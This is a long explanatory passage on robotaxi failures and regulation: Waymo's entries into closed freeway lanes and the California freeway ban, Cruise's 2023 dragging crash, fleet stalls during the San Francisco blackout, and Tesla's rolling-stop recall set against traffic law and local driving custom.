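Road workers and police officers stop traffic or close lanes with whatever suits the place, such as a row of cones, a sign at a ramp, a patrol car or a raised hand. Their signals vary more than those of a stopped school bus, which uses red lights and a stop arm. Temporary instructions from workers and officers override the painted lanes, the traffic lights and the map stored in an automated car. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to follow such instructions. That November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

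### What the car has to work out

A ramp-closure sign is relatively easy to interpret because it uses words. The car still has to work out which ramp the sign refers to and whether the closure is in effect, since crews sometimes leave signs out after work ends. It also has to do this early enough to take another route.

Cones are harder to interpret because the whole row replaces the painted line as the edge of the lane. The gaps between cones on a freeway are often longer than a car, so a car could drive between two without hitting either. The software has to recognize the separate cones as one boundary, allow for a cone that a truck has knocked over, and decide which side is closed.

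Police can direct traffic by the way they drive. In a "traffic break", Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more California Highway Patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes. This gives crews further ahead time to clear debris or a crash. Drivers should usually let police past when they come up from behind with flashing lights, but in a traffic break drivers should stay behind them. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down anyway, guessing that an officer swerving across the lanes with lights on did not want to be passed.

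When someone gives a hand signal, the car has to judge whether that person has authority, which driver the signal is for and how long the instruction lasts. Hogan also asks what happens if the police send a robotaxi down a route that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car would leave its operational design domain (ODD) if it obeyed the officer.

Developers can't collect an example of every such scene because crews lay out closures by hand to suit the road and the work, and may move the cones during the night. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA defined traffic control devices broadly to include signs, signals, markings, "channelization devices" (objects that guide traffic, such as cones) and other devices that use colours, shapes, symbols, words or sounds.

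### From Phoenix to the June recall

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and Waymos entered such zones five more times on 19 April. Crews had planned these closures, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

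On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" near the merge (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

According to the recall report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which the software gave more weight to keeping out of the way than to waiting. The report doesn't describe the other hazards, but traffic is a plausible one. Where lanes merge before roadworks, vehicles crowd into the open lanes and leave the closed lane empty. Software that rates paths mainly by their distance from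 other vehicles would therefore give the closed lane a higher rating.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which helps if the car has missed the closure at the entrance. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had entered a construction zone.

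### The entries in October and November

Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the company's later recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November.

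These are probably the three cars that the DMV says entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that incident to 5 November and an encounter with the highway patrol on Interstate 280 to 6 November. But Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wrote on 17 November that the Interstate 280 encounter had happened the week before. That is more consistent with 9 November for Highway 101 and 10 November for Interstate 280.

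Press reports also disagree about whether the three cars entered together. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, they entered on "separate occasions". The DMV counted the entries as one incident, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) and Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), which cites an email from the department. The cars may still have entered some minutes apart.

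Of the 13 entries into closed lanes in April and May, 12 happened on two days. This suggests a weakness in fleets that groups of human drivers mostly don't have, since cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. Waymo could limit repeat entries by closing a lane on every car's map as soon as one car has wrongly entered it, although the next car may be only seconds behind.

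On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break. Rivers writes that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen where there are no cones or workers, so that improvement may not have applied.

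### The order and the two November recalls

On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused driverless freeway driving in its other markets. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026)). Waymo kept carrying passengers on surface streets and planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

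Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers reports that the one for closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Some press reports give a figure of 3,871, which matches the June recall. NHTSA lists that recall as covering only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo had no software fix for the closed-lane fault when it filed, and it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

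The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the software may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was hidden.

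A red light stays on for as long as drivers have to wait. An officer may raise a hand for only a second or two and expect drivers to remember, so the software has to decide how long the instruction lasts. Suppose the officer changes the signal at random moments, on average once every T seconds. The probability that "stop" still applies after the officer has been hidden for t seconds is then

e^(−t/T)

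If T is 30 seconds, the probability is still 85% after 5 seconds. With the 1% threshold from the flood example, the car would have to wait 138 seconds to move based on elapsed time alone. The officer would usually reappear well before then, and if not, the car could request remote assistance. Waymo completed its update for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

### An "imminent hazard" without a collision

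The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because, according to its statement quoted by ABC News, the cars kept entering active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Waymo replied that the incidents the DMV cited caused no injuries or collisions. Those incidents did not include the collision that led to the hand-signal recall.

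Before granting a permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, according to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC (2026)). Like the definition of safety in ISO 26262, this test sets no numerical threshold, and neither does the term "imminent hazard". The DMV may have used that term to mean that another entry was likely soon. There were 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November, or nearly two a week.

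For a regulator deciding whether to act on entries alone, the lack of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. There were 24 entries in total, including the 13 in April and May for which the recall report mentions no collision. By the 3/n rule from the school bus example, 24 entries without a collision show only that fewer than about one in eight would end in one. If one entry in 200 ended with a car hitting a worker, there would still be an 89% chance of no such collision in 24 entries. These calculations also overstate the evidence, because they treat several cars entering the same closure as independent trials.

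People in a closed lane are also less able to protect themselves than other road users. They may have their backs to the traffic because they rely on the cones to keep it out. There may also be a trench in the lane or a machine reversing across it. In Nolte and colleagues' terms for risk, entering the lane puts the car where it can hurt someone and makes the situation harder to control. In its June letter on the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA similarly describes the consequence of the defect as an increased risk of a crash, and doesn't mention an actual crash.

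The DMV also stressed that the Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". After the Phoenix entries, Waymo had made changes in June and on 6 November, and its cars entered closed lanes after each change. As with the school bus update, the changes may still have had some effect. Waymo may have been driving more freeway miles by autumn, and neither the company nor the regulators appear to have published how many closures the cars avoided. But the entries were still frequent, so the DMV could reasonably act without knowing whether the rate had fallen.

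Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company points to an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. A car that misreads a closure may still detect and avoid people in the closed area. Hogan, who supports the freeway pause, thinks the cars are good enough at avoiding collisions that the Interstate 280 encounter probably wouldn't have ended too badly.

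That argument is reasonable for a typical entry, but an average over all driving can hide a serious danger in rare places. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed lane, and that the risk of an injury crash there is 100 times the human average. If a fleet's injury-crash rate elsewhere were 18% of the human rate, its overall rate would be 19%. The overall rate would barely change, even though road workers would bear most of the added risk.

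The ban, like a pause during school bus hours, moves some passengers into cars with human drivers. The DMV didn't weigh this drawback in its published reasons. The ban still seems justified, because it leaves city service and supervised freeway testing in place, and because Waymo had already tried narrower measures.

### Returning to the freeway

ABC News reports that Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars recognise and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it can resume driverless freeway driving in the state. The department has not set a timeline, according to Potter, and the published conditions don't include a pass mark. Waymo would need to test many different layouts, because repeated success with one arrangement of cones would reveal little about how the cars handle another. It can test real closures through supervised driving and rarer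 situations, such as a traffic break or an officer stepping behind a truck, on a test track.

California has also reduced how much the cars need to infer. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that, under a 2024 state law, emergency officials can send a company an electronic message marking off an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This could work well for a large fire or a long closure, but would be less useful for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may end within minutes.

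Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to give driverless-car companies "notices of noncompliance" when their cars break traffic laws (KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*). These notices could help the DMV find repeated failures that nobody has filmed, but only if an officer sees them.

As of early December, Waymo does not appear to have resumed driverless freeway service or released a software remedy for the closed-lane recall.

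## The Cruise dragging crash and the San Francisco blackout: when stopping or pulling over is not safe

An automated car that is unsure what to do usually stops where it is or pulls over and stops. Stopping would have been right at the flooded road in San Antonio, as would staying stopped at the school bus in Austin. But this fallback caused harm in two events in San Francisco. In October 2023, a robotaxi pulled over with an injured woman underneath it. In December 2025, robotaxis waiting for advice at dark traffic lights helped block the streets during a power cut.

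### The crash on 5th Street

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. After the 2023 crash, it hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and filed Exponent's review with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise. The public version of the review has many passages blacked out, but it gives the timing of the main events to a fraction of a second.

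At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side when their traffic light turned green. A pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking.

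The Cruise car was going just under 18 mph in the lane to the right. Its software was tracking the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own, so the danger to her did not cause it to slow down.

The Nissan carried the woman for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. Half a second later the software sent a command to brake. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

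The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman along the road. Her body held the car back and one wheel spun. The software detected that the wheels' rotations no longer matched 5.8 seconds after the impact. It responded as it would to a mechanical fault, by stopping the car, which came to rest 3 seconds later. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The woman survived with severe injuries.

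### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software could either make an emergency stop and keep the car there or pull over to the edge of the road. It chose based on its estimate of the collision's severity, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors used for this estimate. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

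The software stopped classifying her as a pedestrian shortly before the impact, but recognising her as a person would not have changed its response, because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. According to Exponent's review, the root cause was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map.

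Leaving the lane is a sound rule after most crashes. If another car has scraped a robotaxi's door, staying in traffic blocks the road and risks a second collision. Many American states also tell human drivers to move their cars out of the way, but only if nobody is hurt, which a driver can get out and check. Exponent concluded that an alert human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

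A driverless car can wait for someone to check. Let q be the probability that a person is under the car or against it, and H the harm of moving in that case. Let r be the probability per minute that another vehicle hits the stationary car, K the harm if it does, and w the wait in minutes. If the check is reliable, waiting is better when

qH > rwK

Suppose the two harms are equal, the check takes half a minute, and r is one in 1,000 on a slow city street. The car should wait if the chance that somebody is underneath is more than one in 2,000. On a dark freeway, r might be one in 20, which raises the threshold to one in 40. These figures are invented, but q is far above either threshold after a frontal collision with a possible pedestrian.

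Cruise's remote staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. Koopman argues that after such a crash a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is worth the disruption to traffic. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been under pressure to keep the road clear, because its cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. No direct evidence supports that motive, but it would explain why the car moved so soon.

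In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes a description of the defect, which made cars attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions, such as one with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise stated that the new software would have kept the car still in the 2 October crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car apparently did what it was designed to do after a side impact.

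### Judging the driving before and after the impact

Whether the car drove badly before it hit the woman depends on whether it is compared with a human driver or with what a computer can do. Exponent estimated that a human driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a reasonable human would probably have hit her too. But a computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had been commanded to brake when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

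Koopman objects that the review switches between these benchmarks, excusing the car at some points because a human could not have reacted and at others because the technology was immature. He also points out that the car sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

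The movement after the impact is easier to judge because it is unacceptable under either benchmark. But Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Cruise's lawyers found that the company had tried to show regulators the full video, though connection problems probably disrupted several of the showings and staff did not point out the dragging. Anyone who judged the driving from the shortened account would have concluded that a human had caused the crash and the robotaxi had braked hard. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company has since closed.

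### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In California, drivers treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then crosses in the order they arrived. Waymo's cars follow the same convention and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

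Some of the cars first requested confirmation from remote assistance. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that they did so to verify that it was "safe and appropriate to proceed". A signal that looks dark may only be hidden from the cameras or washed out by glare, and a car that treats a red light as a stop sign could drive into crossing traffic. Waymo introduced the check early in its deployment, and it worked well in smaller outages.

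It also worked for the first hours of this blackout. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when their requests for confirmation rose well above usual. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at the junctions. Waymo had begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back more quickly.

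Once the staff are fully occupied, a small increase in requests can create a backlog. Suppose ordinary driving produces 100 requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds to answer, so Waymo's 70 or so remote agents can handle 140 a minute. If an outage adds 30 requests a minute, every car still gets an answer quickly. If it adds 45, the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes about two minutes to reach an agent.

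These figures are also invented, but California does count a stop as a "stoppage event" once it reaches two minutes, if the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 such stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., among the 829 cars that drove there during those hours. The car continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The stops were not necessarily all at dark signals, since the count may include cars held up by ordinary congestion. Some press and official accounts confuse stops with cars and describe about 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

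Jams also create more work for remote agents, because a car boxed in by stationary vehicles may need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Waymo's flood pauses, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that requests may need sorting so that agents free the cars at the front first. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may work on cars that are still blocked by others.

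### One car and a whole fleet

The cars that entered closed freeway lanes showed that shared software can repeat a mistake across a fleet. In the blackout, each car's decision could be reasonable by itself. One car waiting two minutes at a dark junction is a nuisance that other drivers can usually go round. The harm came from many cars doing this in the same part of the city.

The average time cars spend stuck doesn't show this problem. Suppose 800 cars each spend one minute in every 1,000 stuck. If they get stuck at unrelated times, about one car is stuck at any moment, and remote assistance can deal with it. If a shared cause makes them all get stuck at once, the average is the same, but for that minute 800 cars are stuck in the road with far too few agents to help them. Human drivers also cause gridlock in a blackout, as they did in San Francisco, but they don't all need an answer from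 the same small group of people before they can move.

At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services that day, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, an official told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. The same surge in requests delayed answers on the hotline when the most cars needed to be moved.

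Waymo was slow to provide figures. Its representative told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). The company disclosed its count of stops three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

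On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, some in heavy traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police for the number and reports that passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, but gives no confirmed cause.

### The earthquake objection

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?", warning that thousands of robotaxis might then block the roads when ambulances and fire engines needed them most.

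Waymo has responded by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner, and a way to mark an area as blacked out. The marking gives cars in that area independent evidence that a signal is dark, so they have less need to send a request. Waymo also told the city that it had delayed its pause so that passengers could reach their destinations, and it apologised for the disruption.

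The marking should help in another blackout, but it removes some of the caution that the check provided. A few signals inside a blacked-out area may still work, and a car prepared for dark signals could be more likely to miss a red light. An earthquake would also bring rubble, damaged bridges and crowds in the road, and a car with data on the power cut may still need help with all of those. Smith adds that an outage could take down the wireless network. The cars would then be unable to receive advice or a map update.

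Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules, because its cars had recognised inactive signals and handled them successfully in the vast majority of situations. This is good evidence about how one car handles one junction, but it doesn't address Koopman's objection about what happens when a small proportion of a large fleet needs help at once.

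Smith also questions whether stopping in traffic should count as a fallback. He has proposed a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition in SAE's definitions. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach an acceptable stopped state without help. He argues that if a car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, it may be more accurate to call it Level 3 than Level 4. A minimum standard would rule out a two-minute wait in the middle of a junction, but it would need exceptions. After the collision on 5th Street, for example, the car should have stayed in the middle of the lane.

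On 4 July 2026, many Waymos again failed at the same time, this time without a blackout. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Some had run out of charge (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote. Waymo said it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

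### Rules for stalled fleets

California has begun to regulate fleets as well as individual cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules adopted in April. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and they have two minutes to direct their cars out of an area that emergency officials have marked off. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can limit a fleet's size when safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

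The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute hold. The two-minute rule would have helped less in December, because a company can send an instruction on time to cars that can't follow it because they are boxed in or still waiting for an agent. The power to limit fleet size may matter more, since it lets the department keep the number of cars in proportion to the staff available to help them. To set a good limit, the department would need to know how many requests the cars make on a bad day and how quickly agents can answer them.

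Texas also tightened its rules in June, requiring licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis there blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In October, California added a penalty for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). The penalty might have applied to the 40-minute ambulance delay. Thirty minutes is far too long as a standard for safe driving, because a patient can die or a building burn down in much less time, but the penalty gives companies a reason to have people ready to move a stalled car.

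## Rolling stops and cyclists: when traffic law and driving customs differ

The Waymos that passed school buses and entered closed lanes broke traffic rules by mistake, but Tesla programmed some of its cars to break one deliberately. In October 2020, it released a "rolling stop" feature in a test version of FSD, which let a car pass a stop sign without stopping if the junction seemed clear. Many human drivers do the same, which raises the question of whether an automated car should obey the law as written or drive like the people around it.

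### Tesla's rolling stop

The rolling-stop feature worked only at all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign and drivers cross in the order they arrive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the other conditions: the driver had to enable the feature in the settings, the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

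Human drivers apply a looser version of the same test. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, told Bindley that she does "California rolling stops", but only when it's safe. A full stop adds a few seconds to a trip and seems pointless on an empty street.

Stopping mainly gives a human driver time to look both ways, but an automated car's cameras cover every direction at once. At 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second), a car can stop within about two metres, even if the software takes half a second to react. Tesla's rolling-stop feature may therefore have been safer than rolling stops by human drivers. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no related crashes or injuries, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues".

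NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss Tesla's rolling-stop feature, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided on a recall. It covered 53,822 cars, and the remedy was to disable the feature. According to the recall report, entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

A stronger argument is that the feature's conditions protect a cyclist only if the software detects the cyclist. If it doesn't, the junction seems clear and the car rolls on. A car that always stops gives its software a few more seconds to detect the cyclist, and gives the cyclist time to see what the car is doing. Rare mistakes also add up across a fleet. If 50,000 cars each crossed five such junctions a day, and the software missed somebody once in a million crossings, a car would roll towards an undetected person about every four days. The lack of known crashes is weak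 evidence against this argument, because Tesla first released the feature to a limited group of drivers.

The rolling stop was not a hazard as ISO 26262 defines the term, because the car did what its designers intended. American recall law also covers dangerous designs, so NHTSA did not have to find a malfunction.

The problem continued after Tesla disabled the feature. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD because the software might behave unsafely around intersections. Fortune (2023) reported that the examples in the recall notice included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop.

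### More assertive cars

In 2025, Waymo's cars also began to drive more like people. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes them starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Marc Schreiber told Bindley he was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past its front.

The change was deliberate. Waymo's Chris Ludwick told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. He considered this necessary to expand the service in busy San Francisco.

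Some complaints about the cars concern possible mistakes rather than assertiveness. A Waymo that made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign in San Bruno, California, may have missed the sign. The police pulled it over but could not cite it, because state law had not yet changed. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) covers that change. At a multilane four-way stop, another Waymo did what human drivers often do and moved off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Drossler had also heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

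In October 2025, Tesla let its customers choose a more aggressive driving style by reviving "Mad Max", a mode first offered in 2018, before FSD was available. Reports of cars rolling through stop signs and exceeding speed limits soon followed, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but added that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

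Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, based on 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes violations such as running red lights and entering opposing lanes. Few drivers would defend these as customs, so the crashes provide little evidence about the risk of rolling stops or mild speeding.

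A driverless Tesla has no human driver to take responsibility. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether the company's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. On 9 October, the agency opened a review covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, with no reported crashes. As of early December, it does not appear to have granted or denied the petition.

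### Law, custom and courtesy

Drivers follow local customs and ordinary courtesy as well as the law. The law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, but custom determines how strictly they obey. Custom also settles matters the law leaves open, such as how close to merge in front of another car. Courtesy means giving up something the law lets a driver keep. For example, *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes how a driver in slow traffic may let a pedestrian cross where there is no crossing, and signal this by braking slightly or gesturing.

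A flash of headlights can mean different things under the law and by custom. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash only to show that they are there, and should never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. But many British drivers use it to mean "after you", while in some other countries it usually means "I'm coming through". An automated car that mistakes a warning for an invitation may pull out in front of someone, while the opposite mistake only causes a delay. The car should therefore treat the flash as weak evidence and wait until the other car slows down.

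Sometimes traffic law doesn't settle who should go first. *Confident but incomplete* describes a T-junction where drivers must yield to traffic from the right. If two cars want to turn left while a third goes straight on, each driver must yield to another, and nobody can move until someone gives up their right of way or goes out of turn.

A manoeuvre can also be legal and safe but break a custom. In an example from *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, an automated car changes lanes with ample room on a freeway, but a faster car coming up behind has to brake. The driver behind feels blocked, even though they may be speeding.

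Without a driver to wave or nod, a car communicates mostly through its movement. In *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), Barry Brown and Eric Laurier used public videos to study how other drivers interpreted the movements of Google's self-driving car and of Teslas on Autopilot. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed videos of Waymos and of Teslas using FSD. Some of the cars failed to yield, and others did not go when someone yielded to them.

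Both mistakes can confuse people. A car may slow down because its software is uncertain about an object, but a pedestrian may think it is giving way and step out. If the software then resolves the uncertainty, the car and the pedestrian both start moving. People tend to upload videos of strange events, so these studies show how such encounters go wrong but not how often.

Customs also vary between places. According to *eHMI*, a review of external displays for automated cars, German drivers are very willing to yield where pedestrians have priority, while pedestrians in China prefer to wait until a vehicle has stopped because they don't trust it to yield. A car that slows down without stopping might therefore get a pedestrian to cross in Germany but not in China.

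In *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé and colleagues found that about 42% of the pedestrians they watched at signalled crossings in Strasbourg, France, crossed on red, compared with about 2% in Nagoya, Japan. A car designed for Nagoya's pedestrians would be badly prepared for Strasbourg's. The same problem affects driving policies learned from recordings.

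### Whose driving is normal?

Even on one kind of road in one country, there may be no single custom to copy. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (Beale and Ali, 2025) analysed more than 34 million miles of everyday driving by over 3,400 Americans, recorded between 2010 and 2013. Beale and Ali divided each trip into tenths of a second and sorted the distance driven by speed, gap to the vehicle ahead and position in the lane. Users of their online tool can compare these measures by speed limit, type of road, and the driver's age and gender.

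On roads with a 65 mph limit, men aged 16 to 19 drove 77% of their miles at up to 15 mph above the limit, and women of the same age drove 76%. But the women drove a larger share of their miles at least 7.5 mph over the limit (32%, compared with 28% for the men).

Age made a larger difference to following distance. Drivers aged 16 to 19 were less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead for 48% of the miles in this comparison, compared with 30% for drivers aged 65 to 69. For gaps of less than one second, or 29 metres at 65 mph, the figures were 25% and 11%.

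An automated car that copied the average of all these drivers would speed often and sometimes follow too closely. A developer could copy only the careful drivers, but would need a standard for careful driving that doesn't come from the recordings. The recordings are also more than a decade old, and driving habits may have changed.

### Overtaking a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a case in which law and custom conflict. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has a solid double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in view.

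The researchers approached 35 people, starting with their own professional networks. Of the 18 who took part, 12 worked in universities and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The participants watched a video of the scene, predicted what would happen next and explained why. Some also said, without being asked, what the car should do.

Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected the passenger to take control and pass the cyclist, which is possible only if the car has controls and the passenger can use them, so a robotaxi passenger couldn't do it.

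Only one expert, who was also the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six thought it should overtake. Both sides gave safety as a reason. Those who favoured overtaking argued that a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers, can make the cyclist uncomfortable and may tempt other drivers into risky manoeuvres.

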